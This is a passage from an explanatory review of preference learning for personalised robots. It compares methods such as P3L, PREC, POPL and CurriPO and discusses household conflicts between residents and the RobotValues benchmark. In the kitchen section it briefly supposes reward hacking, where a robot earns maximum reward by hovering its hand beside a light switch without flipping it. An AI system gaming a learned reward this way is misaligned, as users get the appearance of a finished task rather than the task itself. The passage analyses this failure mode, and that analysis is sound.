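- With annotator identity, two trajectories that the same person preferred should be close, and one that somebody else preferred should be farther away.

For each answered comparison, P3L subtracts the embedding of the rejected trajectory from that of the preferred one. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The designers choose how many directions to keep, just as the user of a mixture model chooses the number of goals.

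A principal component has no natural sign. If one end of a direction means "kettle moved" and the other "microwave opened", PCA doesn't indicate which end is better. P3L keeps both signs as separate candidates, and a new user's answers determine the weight of each:

weight of a candidate is proportional to exp(average of log σ(candidate · difference))

The average is over the user's answers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This quantity is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the candidate assigns to the user's choices.

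Suppose there are two components, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). A new user answers two questions, and the differences between the preferred and rejected trajectories are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Both times, the user prefers the trajectory that scores higher on w₁, while the differences on w₂ cancel out.

| Candidate | Probability of first answer | Probability of second answer | Geometric mean | Weight |
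|---|---|---|---|---|
| +w₁ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| −w₁ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| +w₂ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.235 |
| −w₂ | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.235 |

Adding up the weighted candidates gives (0.47 − 0.06, 0.235 − 0.235), or about (0.40, 0). The reward of any trajectory is the product of this list and the trajectory's embedding, so the robot correctly pursues w₁ and ignores w₂.

With only the positive candidates, the weights would be 0.67 and 0.33, and the robot would also pursue w₂, which this user doesn't care about. The result would be worse for a user with the opposite preference on w₁, because weights can't be negative and the robot would still be rewarded for moving in the direction that user dislikes.

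The formula averages over answers, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities. After 20 answers like these, Bayes' rule would give +w₁ a probability of almost 1, but P3L would still give it a weight of 0.47. This does no harm here, because making all rewards smaller doesn't change which behaviour is best. It may also explain why, in a simulated reaching task, P3L was about as accurate with few answers as with many.

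### Four users in a simulated kitchen

The hardest test was a kitchen in which a robot arm could open a microwave, move a kettle, flip a light switch or turn the knob of a burner. Each scripted user wanted only one of these tasks done. Kalra and colleagues compared the methods for two, three and four users. They measured how often the learned reward predicted a user's choices and how often the trained robot completed that user's task.

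| Test | Pooled reward | VPL | P3L with annotator identity | P3L without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two users: choices predicted | 50% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Two users: tasks completed | 27% | 36% | 83% | 33% |
| Three users: choices predicted | 53% | 51% | 84% | 83% |
| Three users: tasks completed | 18% | 13% | 80% | 24% |
| Four users: choices predicted | 55% | 52% | 78% | 72% |
| Four users: tasks completed | 0% | 10% | 66% | 5% |

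With four users, P3L without annotator identity predicted 72% of choices, but the robot completed only 5% of the tasks. VPL predicted hardly better than a coin toss and still completed 10%, all of them for the user who wanted the microwave open. The results for individual users in the three-user kitchen show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

| What the user wants | With identity: choices predicted | With identity: tasks completed | Without identity: choices predicted | Without identity: tasks completed |
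|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave opened | 84% | 53% | 84% | 70% |
| Kettle moved | 83% | 90% | 80% | 3% |
| Light switch flipped | 85% | 97% | 84% | 0% |

For the light switch, the two versions of P3L differ by about one percentage point in accuracy, yet one robot almost always flips the switch and the other never does.

A reward can predict most choices without measuring whether the task was done. Suppose that in 70 of 100 comparisons, one arm reaches the switch and flips it while the other stays away. In the remaining 30, both arms reach the switch but only one flips it. A reward that measures only how close the arm gets to the switch would predict the first 70 correctly and, by chance, about 15 of the rest. Its accuracy would be about 85%, but the robot could earn the maximum reward by holding its hand next to the switch without flipping it. Kalra and colleagues do not report whether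 this happened in their kitchen, but they note that earlier research found that accurate predictions don't ensure the right behaviour.

The robot can also do better than VPL's predictions of a user's choices would suggest. In the three-user kitchen, VPL predicted only 47% of the choices of the user who wanted the microwave open, but the robot opened it in 40% of the runs. The policies learned from recorded trajectories, so the robot may have opened the microwave because many of the recordings showed it being opened. In the reaching task, VPL predicted all of one newcomer's choices and none of another's, yet the robot scored higher on the second newcomer's goal (21.6 compared with 17.5).

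Personalisation led to more time in collisions for one of three users on a simulated highway, even though avoiding them was that user's only goal. The policy from the pooled reward spent an average of 6 out of 30 time steps in collisions, while P3L spent 11 with annotator identity and 20 without it. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the recordings contained too little variety for this goal. A fixed limit on collisions, as in the navigation policy, would avoid the problem.

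### A method run by its rivals

Kalra and colleagues ran VPL themselves, and several of their choices put it at a disadvantage. Its encoder sometimes produced invalid numbers, which stopped training. They call this posterior collapse, but it is a numerical failure, not the ignored latent variable that Kim and Kim described. To prevent it, they cut the number of answers the encoder received at once to 20 in the kitchen and to one in a task with a simulated humanoid. The humanoid task had five types of user, so VPL could not reliably identify a user's type from one either/or answer, while P3L received 250 answers.

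VPL also had less to learn from than in its original tests. The highway task provided only 300 comparisons for training, and users compared whole trajectories instead of single states. Researchers often have to adapt rival methods in this way. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), the source of the next section's experiment with thirty simulated users, changed VPL to accept good or bad labels for single clips.

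VPL nevertheless appears to have ignored z in the two-user kitchen. Its accuracy for each user varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points, but the average for the two users stayed at 50.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8. When predictions improved for one user, they got worse for the other by almost the same amount. A single reward for both users would produce this pattern.

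Training times are also hard to compare. On the humanoid task, training the reward models took about five hours with VPL and between 7 and 14 seconds with P3L, but these figures exclude policy training. P3L then trains a new policy for each user, which took 10 million simulated steps for the humanoid, whereas VPL can train one policy for everybody in advance. The paper's title calls P3L steerable, but its policies do not adapt without retraining.

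The scripted users were much simpler than people. Someone who wants only one of four tasks could pick it from a menu with a single answer, but P3L used 180 comparisons from each new user in the four-user kitchen. At the pace of the participants with paralysis in the study of assistive robots, 180 comparisons would take more than two hours. P3L may need fewer, but it was tested with fewer answers only on the reaching task. Blending several directions would be most useful for people who care about several things at once, such as having a robot that is both quiet and fairly quick, but none of the scripted users did.

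### What annotator identity adds

All three methods need several answers from the new user and must treat them as coming from one person. They differ in whether the training data must also be grouped by person. VPL requires this because its encoder processes one user's answers at a time. A random code for each annotator is enough, so names aren't needed, and Poddar and colleagues note that developers already get a record of which answers came from the same person when people answer questions in batches.

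P3L works without such codes in some tasks. In the reaching task, it predicted 93% of choices with annotator identity and 94% without it. The robot arm could reach for four goals, so the most obvious differences between trajectories were probably the ones users cared about. In the kitchen, trajectories are 280 steps long and can differ in many ways that don't matter to anybody. Annotator identity helps the network find the differences that matter, because the network learns to place trajectories together when the same person preferred them.

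The version without identity is consistent with the limits on separating goals from anonymous comparisons, because it never separates the goals. Its embeddings come from the trajectories alone. The answers enter only when P3L subtracts the rejected trajectory from the preferred one. Reversing an answer turns a difference such as (2, 1) into (−2, −1), which lies on the same line through zero, so PCA finds the same directions unless the average difference changes. When opposing answers balance, that average is close to zero, so the answers have little effect on the directions PCA finds.

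For the two populations in the banana study that split 50:50 on every pair of shelves, P3L would find the same directions and couldn't determine how many people want each shelf. It could still work for a new user, because that user's own answers determine the weights. The ranking condition from that study applies to recovering a population's goals, which this version of P3L doesn't do. The drawback is that the directions describe how trajectories differ, whether or not anyone has a preference about those differences.

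### Keeping a set of candidate rewards

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, keep many complete rewards or policies instead of one model with adjustable numbers. Their method, POPL, treats every answer as a separate test, which a candidate passes if it ranks the two options as the person did. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate passes all the same tests and at least one more. The search works like this:

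1. Start with a large set of random candidates.
2. Put all the answers in random order.
3. Remove the candidates that fail the first answer, then those that fail the second, and so on. If an answer would remove every remaining candidate, skip it.
4. Copy a surviving candidate into a new set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random orders until the new set is full.
6. Change each candidate slightly at random, and start again from step 2.

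When two answers conflict, the one that comes first takes precedence. The order changes every time, so a minority's answers sometimes come first, and candidates that suit the minority survive.

Keeping complete reward functions also preserves how one person's utilities for different states go together. This information is lost when each state has its own separate distribution of utilities. Suppose one group gives states A and B a value of 1 and state C a value of 0, while a group of equal size does the reverse. Every state then has the same distribution, half ones and half zeros. But a trajectory through A and B is worth 2 to the first group and 0 to the second, while one through B and C is worth 1 to both. POPL can distinguish the two trajectories because each candidate reward function values all three states the way one group does.

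Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if nobody makes mistakes, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal. But a Pareto-optimal policy need not be the best one for any group, as the corridor example shows. The majority there ranks the passes close, medium, wide, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Suppose the first three answers in a random order are "medium over wide" from the majority, "medium over close" from the minority and "close over wide" from the majority. The only ranking consistent with all three is medium, close, wide, which neither group holds. With other random orders, all six possible rankings can survive. Rankings that nobody holds can be useful compromises, and the medium pass is a good one, but POPL can't distinguish them from the rankings of real people. Mistaken answers also sometimes come first, and a candidate that suits no one may then survive.

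In a simulated grid, POPL found policies for people who wanted a robot to use the top door and for people who preferred the bottom one. Retraining the last layer of a standard model many times produced policies for only one of the groups. On simulated robot arms, where one group wanted slow, safe movements and another wanted speed, POPL found better policies for each group and better compromises between them. The researchers created all these groups themselves, and having only two groups is an easy test for a method that keeps a large set of candidates.

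A robot can choose a candidate for a newcomer by checking which one best matches their answers. In a simple test without a robot, the researchers did this with a set of answers 2% the size of the training data, all from the same group. However, the newcomer can only get a candidate that the search has already found. POPL finds candidates by making random changes, without the gradients that normally guide neural network training. In the robot experiments, it varied only the last layer of each network, so it couldn't produce any behaviour that the earlier layers can't represent.

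## Simulated robots: serving thirty users with a few policies

P3L trains a new policy for every user. This is a problem for a company that has to test each policy for safety before a robot may use it, because every new user adds more testing. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, by researchers at Yonsei University, Georgia Tech and Hyundai Motor, addresses this problem from the point of view of the deployer, the company that puts the robots into use. A deployer usually has only a few labels from each user, and some of those are wrong, so a reward learned from one person's labels alone is unreliable.

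Their example is the powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that fits over paralysed or weakened legs. The FDA (2015), which regulates medical devices in the United States, put exoskeletons in a class of products that must meet "special controls". LegalFix's copy of the rule, *Powered lower extremity exoskeleton*, lists software verification, validation and hazard analysis among these controls. If testing one policy cost $100,000 (a made-up figure), the cost per person would be $50 for a policy shared by 2,000 people and $100,000 for a policy made for one. A steerable policy may not avoid this expense, because testers would have to cover its whole range of settings.

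The researchers therefore let the deployer choose a few policies and give each user the one that suits them best. *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies* (Ivanov and Ben-Porat, 2024) had described the same problem for healthcare and self-driving cars, where the approval process also limits how many policies a company can offer.

### Sorting users while learning their rewards

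The method is called PREC, short for Preference-based Reward Clustering. Users watch short clips of a robot and label each one good or bad. PREC then works like this:

1. A network called the encoder turns each state and action into 128 numbers. It learns from everyone's recordings by predicting how the robot's state will change in the next step. This stage uses no labels, so wrong labels can't distort it. The researchers then freeze the encoder.
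2. The deployer chooses the number of groups. Each group gets its own reward network, which turns the 128 numbers into a reward. The probability that a member calls a clip good is σ(average reward over the clip).
3. The algorithm puts each user in the group whose reward gives their labels the highest probability.
4. It refits each group's reward, counting the members' labels in full and everyone else's at 5%.
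5. After eight rounds of steps 3 and 4, it trains one policy per group from the recordings.

Steps 3 and 4 are a variant of expectation maximization, which also sorted the workers' demonstrations in the surface-refinishing study.

Fifty labels are very few for training a neural network, but usually enough for choosing among five existing ones. Suppose one group's reward typically gives each of a user's labels a probability of 60%, and another group's gives each 50%. A single label then favours the first group by only 1.2 to 1, but fifty labels together favour it by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,000 to 1.

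The researchers call the 5% weight a leak. It keeps a small group's reward from fitting the quirks of a few labels, but it also pulls that reward towards what everyone else wants. If 30 users give 50 labels each, a group of six has 300 labels of its own, and the other 24 users add the equivalent of 60. A group of two has 100 of its own and the equivalent of 70 from outside. A group of one has only 50 of its own and the equivalent of 72.5 from outside, so the other users together influence its reward more than its member does.

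The researchers prove that the alternation never lowers a score for how well the groups explain the labels, as long as the groups' assumed shares stay fixed. The algorithm can still settle on a mediocre grouping that no single step improves.

### Three measures of welfare

A deployer who compares one policy with several has to combine the satisfaction of many users into one figure. The researchers use three measures, where u₁ to u_N are the users' utilities:

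- utilitarian welfare = (u₁ + … + u_N) / N
- egalitarian welfare = mean utility of the worst-off 30% of users
- Nash welfare = (u₁ × … × u_N)^(1/N), the geometric mean

Suppose ten people use a walking robot. Six want speed, three want a steady gait, and one wants it to save energy. The deployer can offer a single shared policy or two policies, one fast and one steady.

| | One shared policy | Two policies |
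|---|---|---|
| Utility of the six who want speed | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Utility of the three who want steadiness | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Utility of the one who wants to save energy | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Utilitarian welfare | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Egalitarian welfare (worst-off three) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Nash welfare | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Utility of the single worst-off person | 0.30 | 0.20 |

All three measures rise with the second policy, although the person who wants to save energy loses half of their utility. The egalitarian measure rises despite this loss because it averages over three people, and the other two gain a great deal. If it covered only the worst-off person, as some definitions do, the shared policy would score higher.

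Nash welfare is more sensitive to low utilities than the ordinary mean. Raising one person from 0.2 to 0.4 increases it as much as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8, and it falls to zero if anyone has a utility of zero. It cannot exceed utilitarian welfare for the same people. One entry in the paper's results breaks this rule, with a Nash welfare of 0.421 and a utilitarian welfare of 0.413 for a version of PREC without the encoder or the leak, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

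PREC groups people by how they label clips and then trains the policies, so it doesn't maximise any of these measures directly. Ivanov and Ben-Porat instead match users to policies and adjust the policies together to maximise total welfare.

### Thirty scripted users and four robots

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated robots that learn to move: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Each clip of a robot's movement is described by three features with values between 0 and 1. For Hopper and Walker2d, the features are energy efficiency, steady posture and a regular gait. For HalfCheetah and Ant, they are steady posture, keeping direction and keeping to a target speed. Each of the 30 scripted users has weights on the features that add up to 1, and calls a clip good if the weighted sum of its features is above 0.5.

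For example, a Hopper clip might score 0.9 for posture and 0.3 for the other two features. A user who gives posture a weight of 0.7 scores the clip 0.72 and calls it good, while a user who gives posture a weight of 0.1 scores it 0.36 and calls it bad.

Users labelled different clips, so the algorithm couldn't simply check who agreed with whom. To measure the grouping, the researchers used the silhouette score, which compares a user's average distance from the rest of their group (a) with their average distance from the nearest other group (b):

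silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A user at an average distance of 0.1 from their own group and 0.4 from the next scores 0.75. A negative score means that the user is closer to another group. The distances are between the users' true weights, which PREC never receives. These are the averages over the four robots, with 50 labels per user:

| Basis of the grouping | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
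|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| A separate neural network for each user | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Each user's estimated weights on the true features | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With two groups, PREC scored barely higher than the best alternative, but with five it scored twice as high. The alternative had access to the three true features, but it estimated each user's weights from that user's 50 labels before forming groups, so the errors in those estimates carried over into the grouping. PREC's relative lead was smaller on Walker2d with five groups, where it scored 0.37 and the best alternative 0.25.

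All thirty users applied the same threshold of 0.5, which makes the task easier than it would be with people. The annotators who rated parking spots for Astro differed in strictness. PREC could put a strict user and a lenient one in different groups even if they want the same thing, a problem that pairwise comparisons avoid.

### Which users the groups helped

For the welfare test, each user gave 50 labels on Hopper and Walker2d and 100 on the other two robots. The researchers corrupted either 16% or 28% of the labels. They flipped some, deleted others, marked close calls as ties, or made the user judge a clip mainly by its ending.

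The researchers compared PREC with a pooled reward and with a separate reward for each user. They also tested VPL and IdEmb, which share one reward network across users but give each user a personal code. VPL infers this code, a latent variable, from the user's labels, while IdEmb learns a code for each user's identity. With clean labels, PREC with three or five groups had the highest welfare on all three measures for all four robots, and this advantage largely persisted with corrupted labels. The paper shows the comparison only in charts, and the researchers used their own adaptations of VPL and IdEmb, which may not perform as well as the originals.

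Exact figures are available for PREC itself, averaged over two, three and five groups:

| Robot | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Egalitarian, without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Ant | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Walker2d | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

On Ant, PREC beat its rivals but still served the worst-off 30% of users poorly, giving them an average utility of only 0.17. The last column shows that the leak helped the worst-off users in these tests, most of all on Walker2d, even though it lets users outside a group influence that group's reward. This benefit depended on a good encoder. With an ordinary network in place of the encoder, adding the leak lowered all three measures on Hopper.

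### When separate models overtake groups

A reward learned only from one user's labels has errors because there are too few of them. A reward learned from a group's labels has smaller errors, but it reflects the group's goal, which may differ from the user's. Suppose the squared error from limited data is 4 divided by the number of labels, and members of a group of six differ from the group's average goal by a squared distance of 0.03.

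| Labels per user | Error with a separate reward | Error with a group reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4/50 = 0.080 | 4/300 + 0.03 = 0.043 |
| 111 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 500 | 4/500 = 0.008 | 4/3,000 + 0.03 = 0.031 |

More labels make both rewards more precise, but they don't reduce the 0.03. With enough labels, the separate reward therefore does better, and it needs fewer labels to do so if the members of a group want quite different things.

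The researchers found this reversal when they varied the number of labels per user on Hopper. PREC did much better than separate rewards with 10 to 50 labels, but separate rewards gave the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare with 500. The pooled reward did surprisingly well for the worst-off users when labels were few, but its results for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels, which the researchers attribute to conflicting labels.

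Whether 500 labels are realistic depends on the users. At four seconds each, the labels take about 33 minutes. Participants with paralysis needed 44 seconds for a comparison, and at that rate 500 labels would take about six hours, although a good/bad label may be quicker to give. Groups may therefore work better than separate models for the people most likely to need a medical exoskeleton. Even with enough labels, a deployer may choose groups to reduce testing.

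### A majority goal and its opponents

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) trains a single policy and tries to make its training labels more reliable. It assumes that a majority of users, possibly only 51%, share one goal, while the others may be careless or want something else.

Every user compares the same pairs of clips, and the method measures how closely each user's answers vary with every other user's (their covariance). It uses the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix to weight each user, then takes a weighted vote on every pair of clips. If users make mistakes independently, a user's weight is proportional to 2 × accuracy − 1, where accuracy is how often the user's answers agree with the majority's goal.

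For example, if one user is 90% accurate and two are 60% accurate, their weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.2. A plain majority vote is right 79% of the time. The weighted vote always follows the first user, so it is right 90% of the time. The method can calculate the weights without knowing any correct answers. In simulations with 7, 11 or 15 users, the weighted vote beat the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, typically by less than four percentage points. Robots trained on the better labels also performed better, especially when some users were much less accurate than others.

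Someone who always wants the opposite of the majority gets a negative weight, so their vote for one clip counts as a vote for the other. Their answers help train the robot to do what they don't want. This is sensible if they are trying to sabotage the training, but it is a poor way to treat people who sincerely hold a minority preference.

Chhan and colleagues also used the weights to find such minorities. They simulated 15 users of Hopper, of whom 11 wanted it to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. On clips from an early stage of training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of a threshold near zero. Among 150 users split 110 to 40, a standard clustering method found two groups without the number of groups being specified in advance. A separate weighted vote within each group then produced labels with an error rate of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority.

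Later in training, the same test found only one group. By then the robot had learned to combine running and jumping, so the clips that pleased one group also pleased the other. A deployer who had divided these users at the early stage would have validated two policies when one was enough. But the result also means that the test can miss a minority until the clips include behaviour its members object to.

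The main practical obstacle is that every user has to label every pair, whereas PREC's users can label different clips. All the users in this study were simulated too.

### Several experts behind one reward

Neither of these studies used human labels. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, did, including comparisons of simulated robots' movements by 100 crowdworkers. Their model contains four reward networks, called experts, and a gate that looks at a trajectory and decides how much each expert counts:

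reward = g₁ × reward from expert 1 + … + g₄ × reward from expert 4

The weights g₁ to g₄ add up to 1 and depend on the trajectory, not on who is judging it. If one worker prefers a fast run and another a steady one, PrefMoE predicts the same answer for both. It is therefore a more flexible pooled reward, while PREC gives different groups different rewards.

The flexibility did help. On six locomotion tasks, policies trained with four experts averaged 84.3 on a standard scale, compared with 77.4 for one expert. On two maze tasks the averages were 55.0 and 48.6, and on five robot-arm tasks, which used labels from 10 people, 74.6% and 73.4%. (The text of the paper contradicts its own results table on which model did better in the medium-sized maze.)

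To test whether diversity explained the gain, Yuan and colleagues varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 but kept the total number of comparisons fixed. One expert did about as well as four with 10 annotators but much worse with 100, while the four experts were hardly affected. This suggests that the benefit isn't simply due to a larger network. However, a larger crowd can bring more careless answers as well as more goals, and four experts were also less affected by random errors. When the researchers randomly flipped an extra 30% of labels, four experts kept 88% of their original score, compared with 74% for one expert.

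The scores measure success at the benchmark's task, such as running fast without falling. Nobody checked whether any of the 100 workers liked the result. PrefMoE therefore shows that a robot can learn a common task from people who judge by different criteria, but it doesn't show that the robot can satisfy each of them.

### One user's policy as another's starting point

PREC assumes that the main difficulty is learning what each user wants. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026), who also worked on PREC, study users whose wishes are already clear but hard for a robot to carry out. They start with a separate reward model for each user that correctly predicts at least 90% of that user's choices. Some of these rewards still give almost no guidance to a robot that is just starting to learn.

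Suppose a user's satisfaction is exp(−(speed − 5)²). When a robot improves from speed 0 to speed 1, satisfaction rises from practically zero to one ten-millionth, which is too small a gain for trial and error to detect. Going from speed 4 to 4.2 raises it from 0.37 to 0.53. A policy trained for a user who likes speed 4 is therefore a good starting point for a user who likes speed 5.

Their method, CurriPO, looks for such starting points automatically:

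1. It keeps every policy trained so far and scores each one with every user's reward model.
2. It sets aside users for whom no existing policy reaches the 60th percentile of recorded behaviour, because their goals are still out of reach.
3. Among the rest, it picks the user with the worst service and continues training from the policy that suits them best. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one.
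4. It adds the result to the collection and repeats. At the end, each user gets the policy that their own reward model scores highest.

With 100 scripted users who wanted HalfCheetah to run at different speeds, average satisfaction was 0.51 with CurriPO and 0.35 with separate training for each user. The worst-served user's satisfaction was 0.24 with CurriPO and 0.001 with separate training. In the experiments with 100 users, CurriPO took 1.6 hours to train, and separate training took 22 hours. For users who wanted the highest speed, extending separate training to 3.2 million steps left satisfaction at 0.001. When Kim and Choi shuffled the order of the training stages that led to the highest speed, satisfaction at that speed fell from 0.45 to 0.13.

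These results complicate the comparison between groups and individuals. If a separate reward leads to a poor policy, there may have been too few labels, or training may have failed even though the reward was accurate. Collecting 500 labels solves only the first problem. Differences between users are an obstacle when a method pools their labels, but here they supply the intermediate goals that make training possible, which would be missing if every user wanted speed 5.

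CurriPO doesn't let the deployer set the number of policies. Its limit on training time allows at most 24 new policies, which is manageable for 100 users but is twice the number of users in the smaller, 12-user experiment. It also needs an accurate reward model for every user, so it can't replace PREC when labels are scarce.

### People who fit no group

Anyone deploying PREC has to choose the number of groups before seeing how well they work. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) treats the number as unknown, but it assumes that everyone in a group has the same preferences. If users' weights are spread evenly, there is no correct number, and each additional group only improves the average fit slightly. More groups also help only if each one contains similar people. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*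 (2026), a language model trained on film ratings did better with several groups than with one, but the gain depended on grouping people by similarity instead of at random.

PREC assigns every user to a group, and the assignment can look certain even when the fit is poor. Suppose one group's reward gives each of a user's labels a probability of 50% and the next best gives each 45%. After 50 labels, the first group is favoured by 194 to 1, although its reward predicts this user's labels no better than a coin toss. The deployer should therefore check how well the chosen reward fits the user's labels, as well as how far it beats the others.

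A user may fit poorly because they label carelessly or because they have an unusual but consistent goal, like the one who wanted to save energy. The nearest group's policy may serve a careless labeler well, but a user with an unusual goal needs more labels and perhaps their own policy. PREC's good/bad labels don't distinguish these users when each clip appears only once, so the deployer would have to show some clips again, as with the repeated questions about a 60:40 split.

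## Household robots: several people with conflicting wishes

Maya has come home from a night shift and wants the flat to stay quiet until the afternoon. Her flatmate Tom has friends coming at noon and wants the robot to vacuum. Even with a perfect model of what both people want, how strongly and why, the robot would still have to decide whether to start vacuuming.

Personalisation works when a robot can treat people separately. The thirty simulated users could each have a different policy because one user's policy didn't affect the others. But Maya hears the noise whoever asked for it. Better models of the two residents can help the robot find an option that suits both. For example, if Tom only cares about the crumbs in the kitchen, the robot could sweep there quietly. If no option suits both, the robot needs a rule for settling the conflict, which models of each person's preferences don't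 provide.

### Reasons that support and attack

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a rule based on gradual argumentation, which represents a dispute as a network of arguments with strengths. Each option is an argument, and so is each person's reason and each relevant observation by the robot. An argument can support or attack another. Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and all the options start with the same score. The robot then works inwards from the outermost reasons to the options:

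1. For each argument, it adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts the strengths of the attackers. The result is E.
2. If E is positive, strength = base + (1 − base) × E² / (1 + E²). Otherwise, strength = base − base × E² / (1 + E²).
3. It carries out the strongest option. If there is a tie, it can ask the users for more reasons.

Suppose a robot can either vacuum or stay quiet, and both options start at 0.5. Tom wants it to vacuum because there are crumbs on the floor (0.5) and his friends are coming (0.7). Maya wants quiet because she needs to sleep (0.8). Each reason supports one option and attacks the other. For vacuuming, E = 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.4, which gives a strength of 0.57. For quiet, E is −0.4 and the strength is 0.43, so the robot vacuums. If Tom's friends cancel, the robot drops that reason and stays quiet without retraining, because quiet now has a strength of 0.54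 and vacuuming 0.46.

Now suppose the friends are still coming, but the robot notices that Maya's bedroom door is open, an observation with a base score of 0.5. The effect depends on where the designer connects it:

| Role of the open door | Vacuum | Stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the network | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Supports Maya's reason | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Attacks vacuuming and supports quiet | 0.495 | 0.505 |

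The same fact reverses the decision at one position in the network and barely affects it at another. Civit and colleagues found the same pattern in their own, larger network. Arguments connected directly to an option changed its strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while those further away changed it by about 0.01 at most. Whoever draws the network therefore has a lot of influence over whose wishes prevail.

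People can also gain an advantage through how they present their reasons. When every reason for one of two options counts equally against the other, the side with the larger total always wins. Tom could raise his total by splitting one reason into two, and either he or Maya could exaggerate a base score. Civit and colleagues suggest adding a safety layer to detect users who manipulate the result. But the method makes the decision easy to inspect, so Maya could at least see which of Tom's reasons outweighed hers and challenge it.

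### An evaluation by calculation

Civit and colleagues applied the method to a robot that tests older people's balance and walking to assess their frailty. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the person being tested may disagree about repeating it. The researchers collected the arguments by observing tests and holding design sessions with healthcare professionals and care recipients.

In one example, the caregiver gives two reasons for repeating a test, but the care recipient is short of time. Repeating the test scores 0.6 and not repeating it scores 0.4. Then the care recipient loses their balance, which activates an argument about the risk of falling, and not repeating the test scores higher, by 0.505 to 0.495.

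For the evaluation, the researchers calculated the decision for every combination of active arguments, with all base scores at 0.5:

| Conflict | Combinations | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the care recipient wants to repeat | 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Only the caregiver wants to repeat | 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |

The robot appears very cautious here largely because of how the combinations were counted. Any one of four observations activates the argument about falling, so it is active in 15 of the 16 combinations. Real patients will not show every combination equally often. When the researchers removed the arguments about falling, the second conflict was much closer, with 39.2% for repeating and 49.5% against.

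In the calculations, the robot responds to new reasons and becomes more cautious when the risk of falling has a higher base score. No caregivers or patients took part in this evaluation, so it doesn't show whether people who lose such a dispute would accept the result.

### Default priorities in robot planners

Many newer robots have no explicit rule for conflicts. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, plans their actions, so its training determines which considerations come first. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten such models with a benchmark called RobotValues.

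The scenarios were built almost entirely with AI. Language models received descriptions of people in 64 countries, drawn from the World Values Survey, along with a room and a time of day. For each scenario, they wrote a household situation and 17 possible actions for the robot, each favouring a different value. They also wrote how each person affected might react to each action, and used these reactions to name the value behind the action. An image generator produced the robot's view of the scene. Automatic filters and a manual check of the images reduced 16,000 scenarios to 8,707, with about seven actions each.

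In one scenario, a robot encounters water on the hallway floor and a woman crying against the wall. It can mop the floor for safety or comfort the woman. Other scenarios involve conflicts between values such as privacy, efficiency and personal autonomy.

The ten models came from the Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2, Molmo2, RoboBrain, InternVL and RLDX-1 families. When the researchers asked for the most appropriate action, the models tended to favour safety and accommodation, which means fitting in with people's routines. They chose privacy-protecting actions much less often. This may be a real bias, but the language models proposed actions for every value in every situation, and privacy may have been a minor concern in many of them.

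The researchers then told the models which value to put first. When this value was already behind a model's default choice, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted with the default, the model did so only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. Even models that could identify the value behind an action followed conflicting instructions only 16% to 29% of the time. A household that asked for more privacy might therefore see little change.

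Training one small model on part of the collection raised its accuracy on conflicting requests in the remaining scenarios from 18% to 78%. Most of the ten models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may also follow such instructions better.

Even a robot that follows instructions perfectly can't obey both Maya and Tom when their wishes conflict. RobotValues mostly tests which value a robot puts first, and much less whose wish it puts first. Only 37% of its images show two or more people, and no real resident judged any of the actions.

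### Residents who are not the owner

A robot may also treat residents differently according to who set it up. *Understanding Social Appropriateness Perceptions in Secondary Users of Domestic Robots* (2026), which Rachel Ruddy co-wrote, examines the views of secondary users, who would use a home robot every day but are not expected to own it. If Tom bought the robot, Maya is a secondary user.

In an exploratory design workshop, researchers analysed how ninety students from Mexico defined and reasoned about appropriate behaviour. The students' judgements depended on context, people's roles and relationships, and individual boundaries. The researchers concluded that primary and secondary users can judge the same behaviour differently, and that designers should treat appropriateness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property.

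A robot that learns only from its owner would therefore miss some of what other residents object to. Tom may find vacuuming at ten in the morning appropriate, while Maya finds it inconsiderate. But a workshop with students is more useful for learning what reasons people give than for estimating how often households disagree, and older residents or families with children might have quite different concerns.

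### Four rules for one morning

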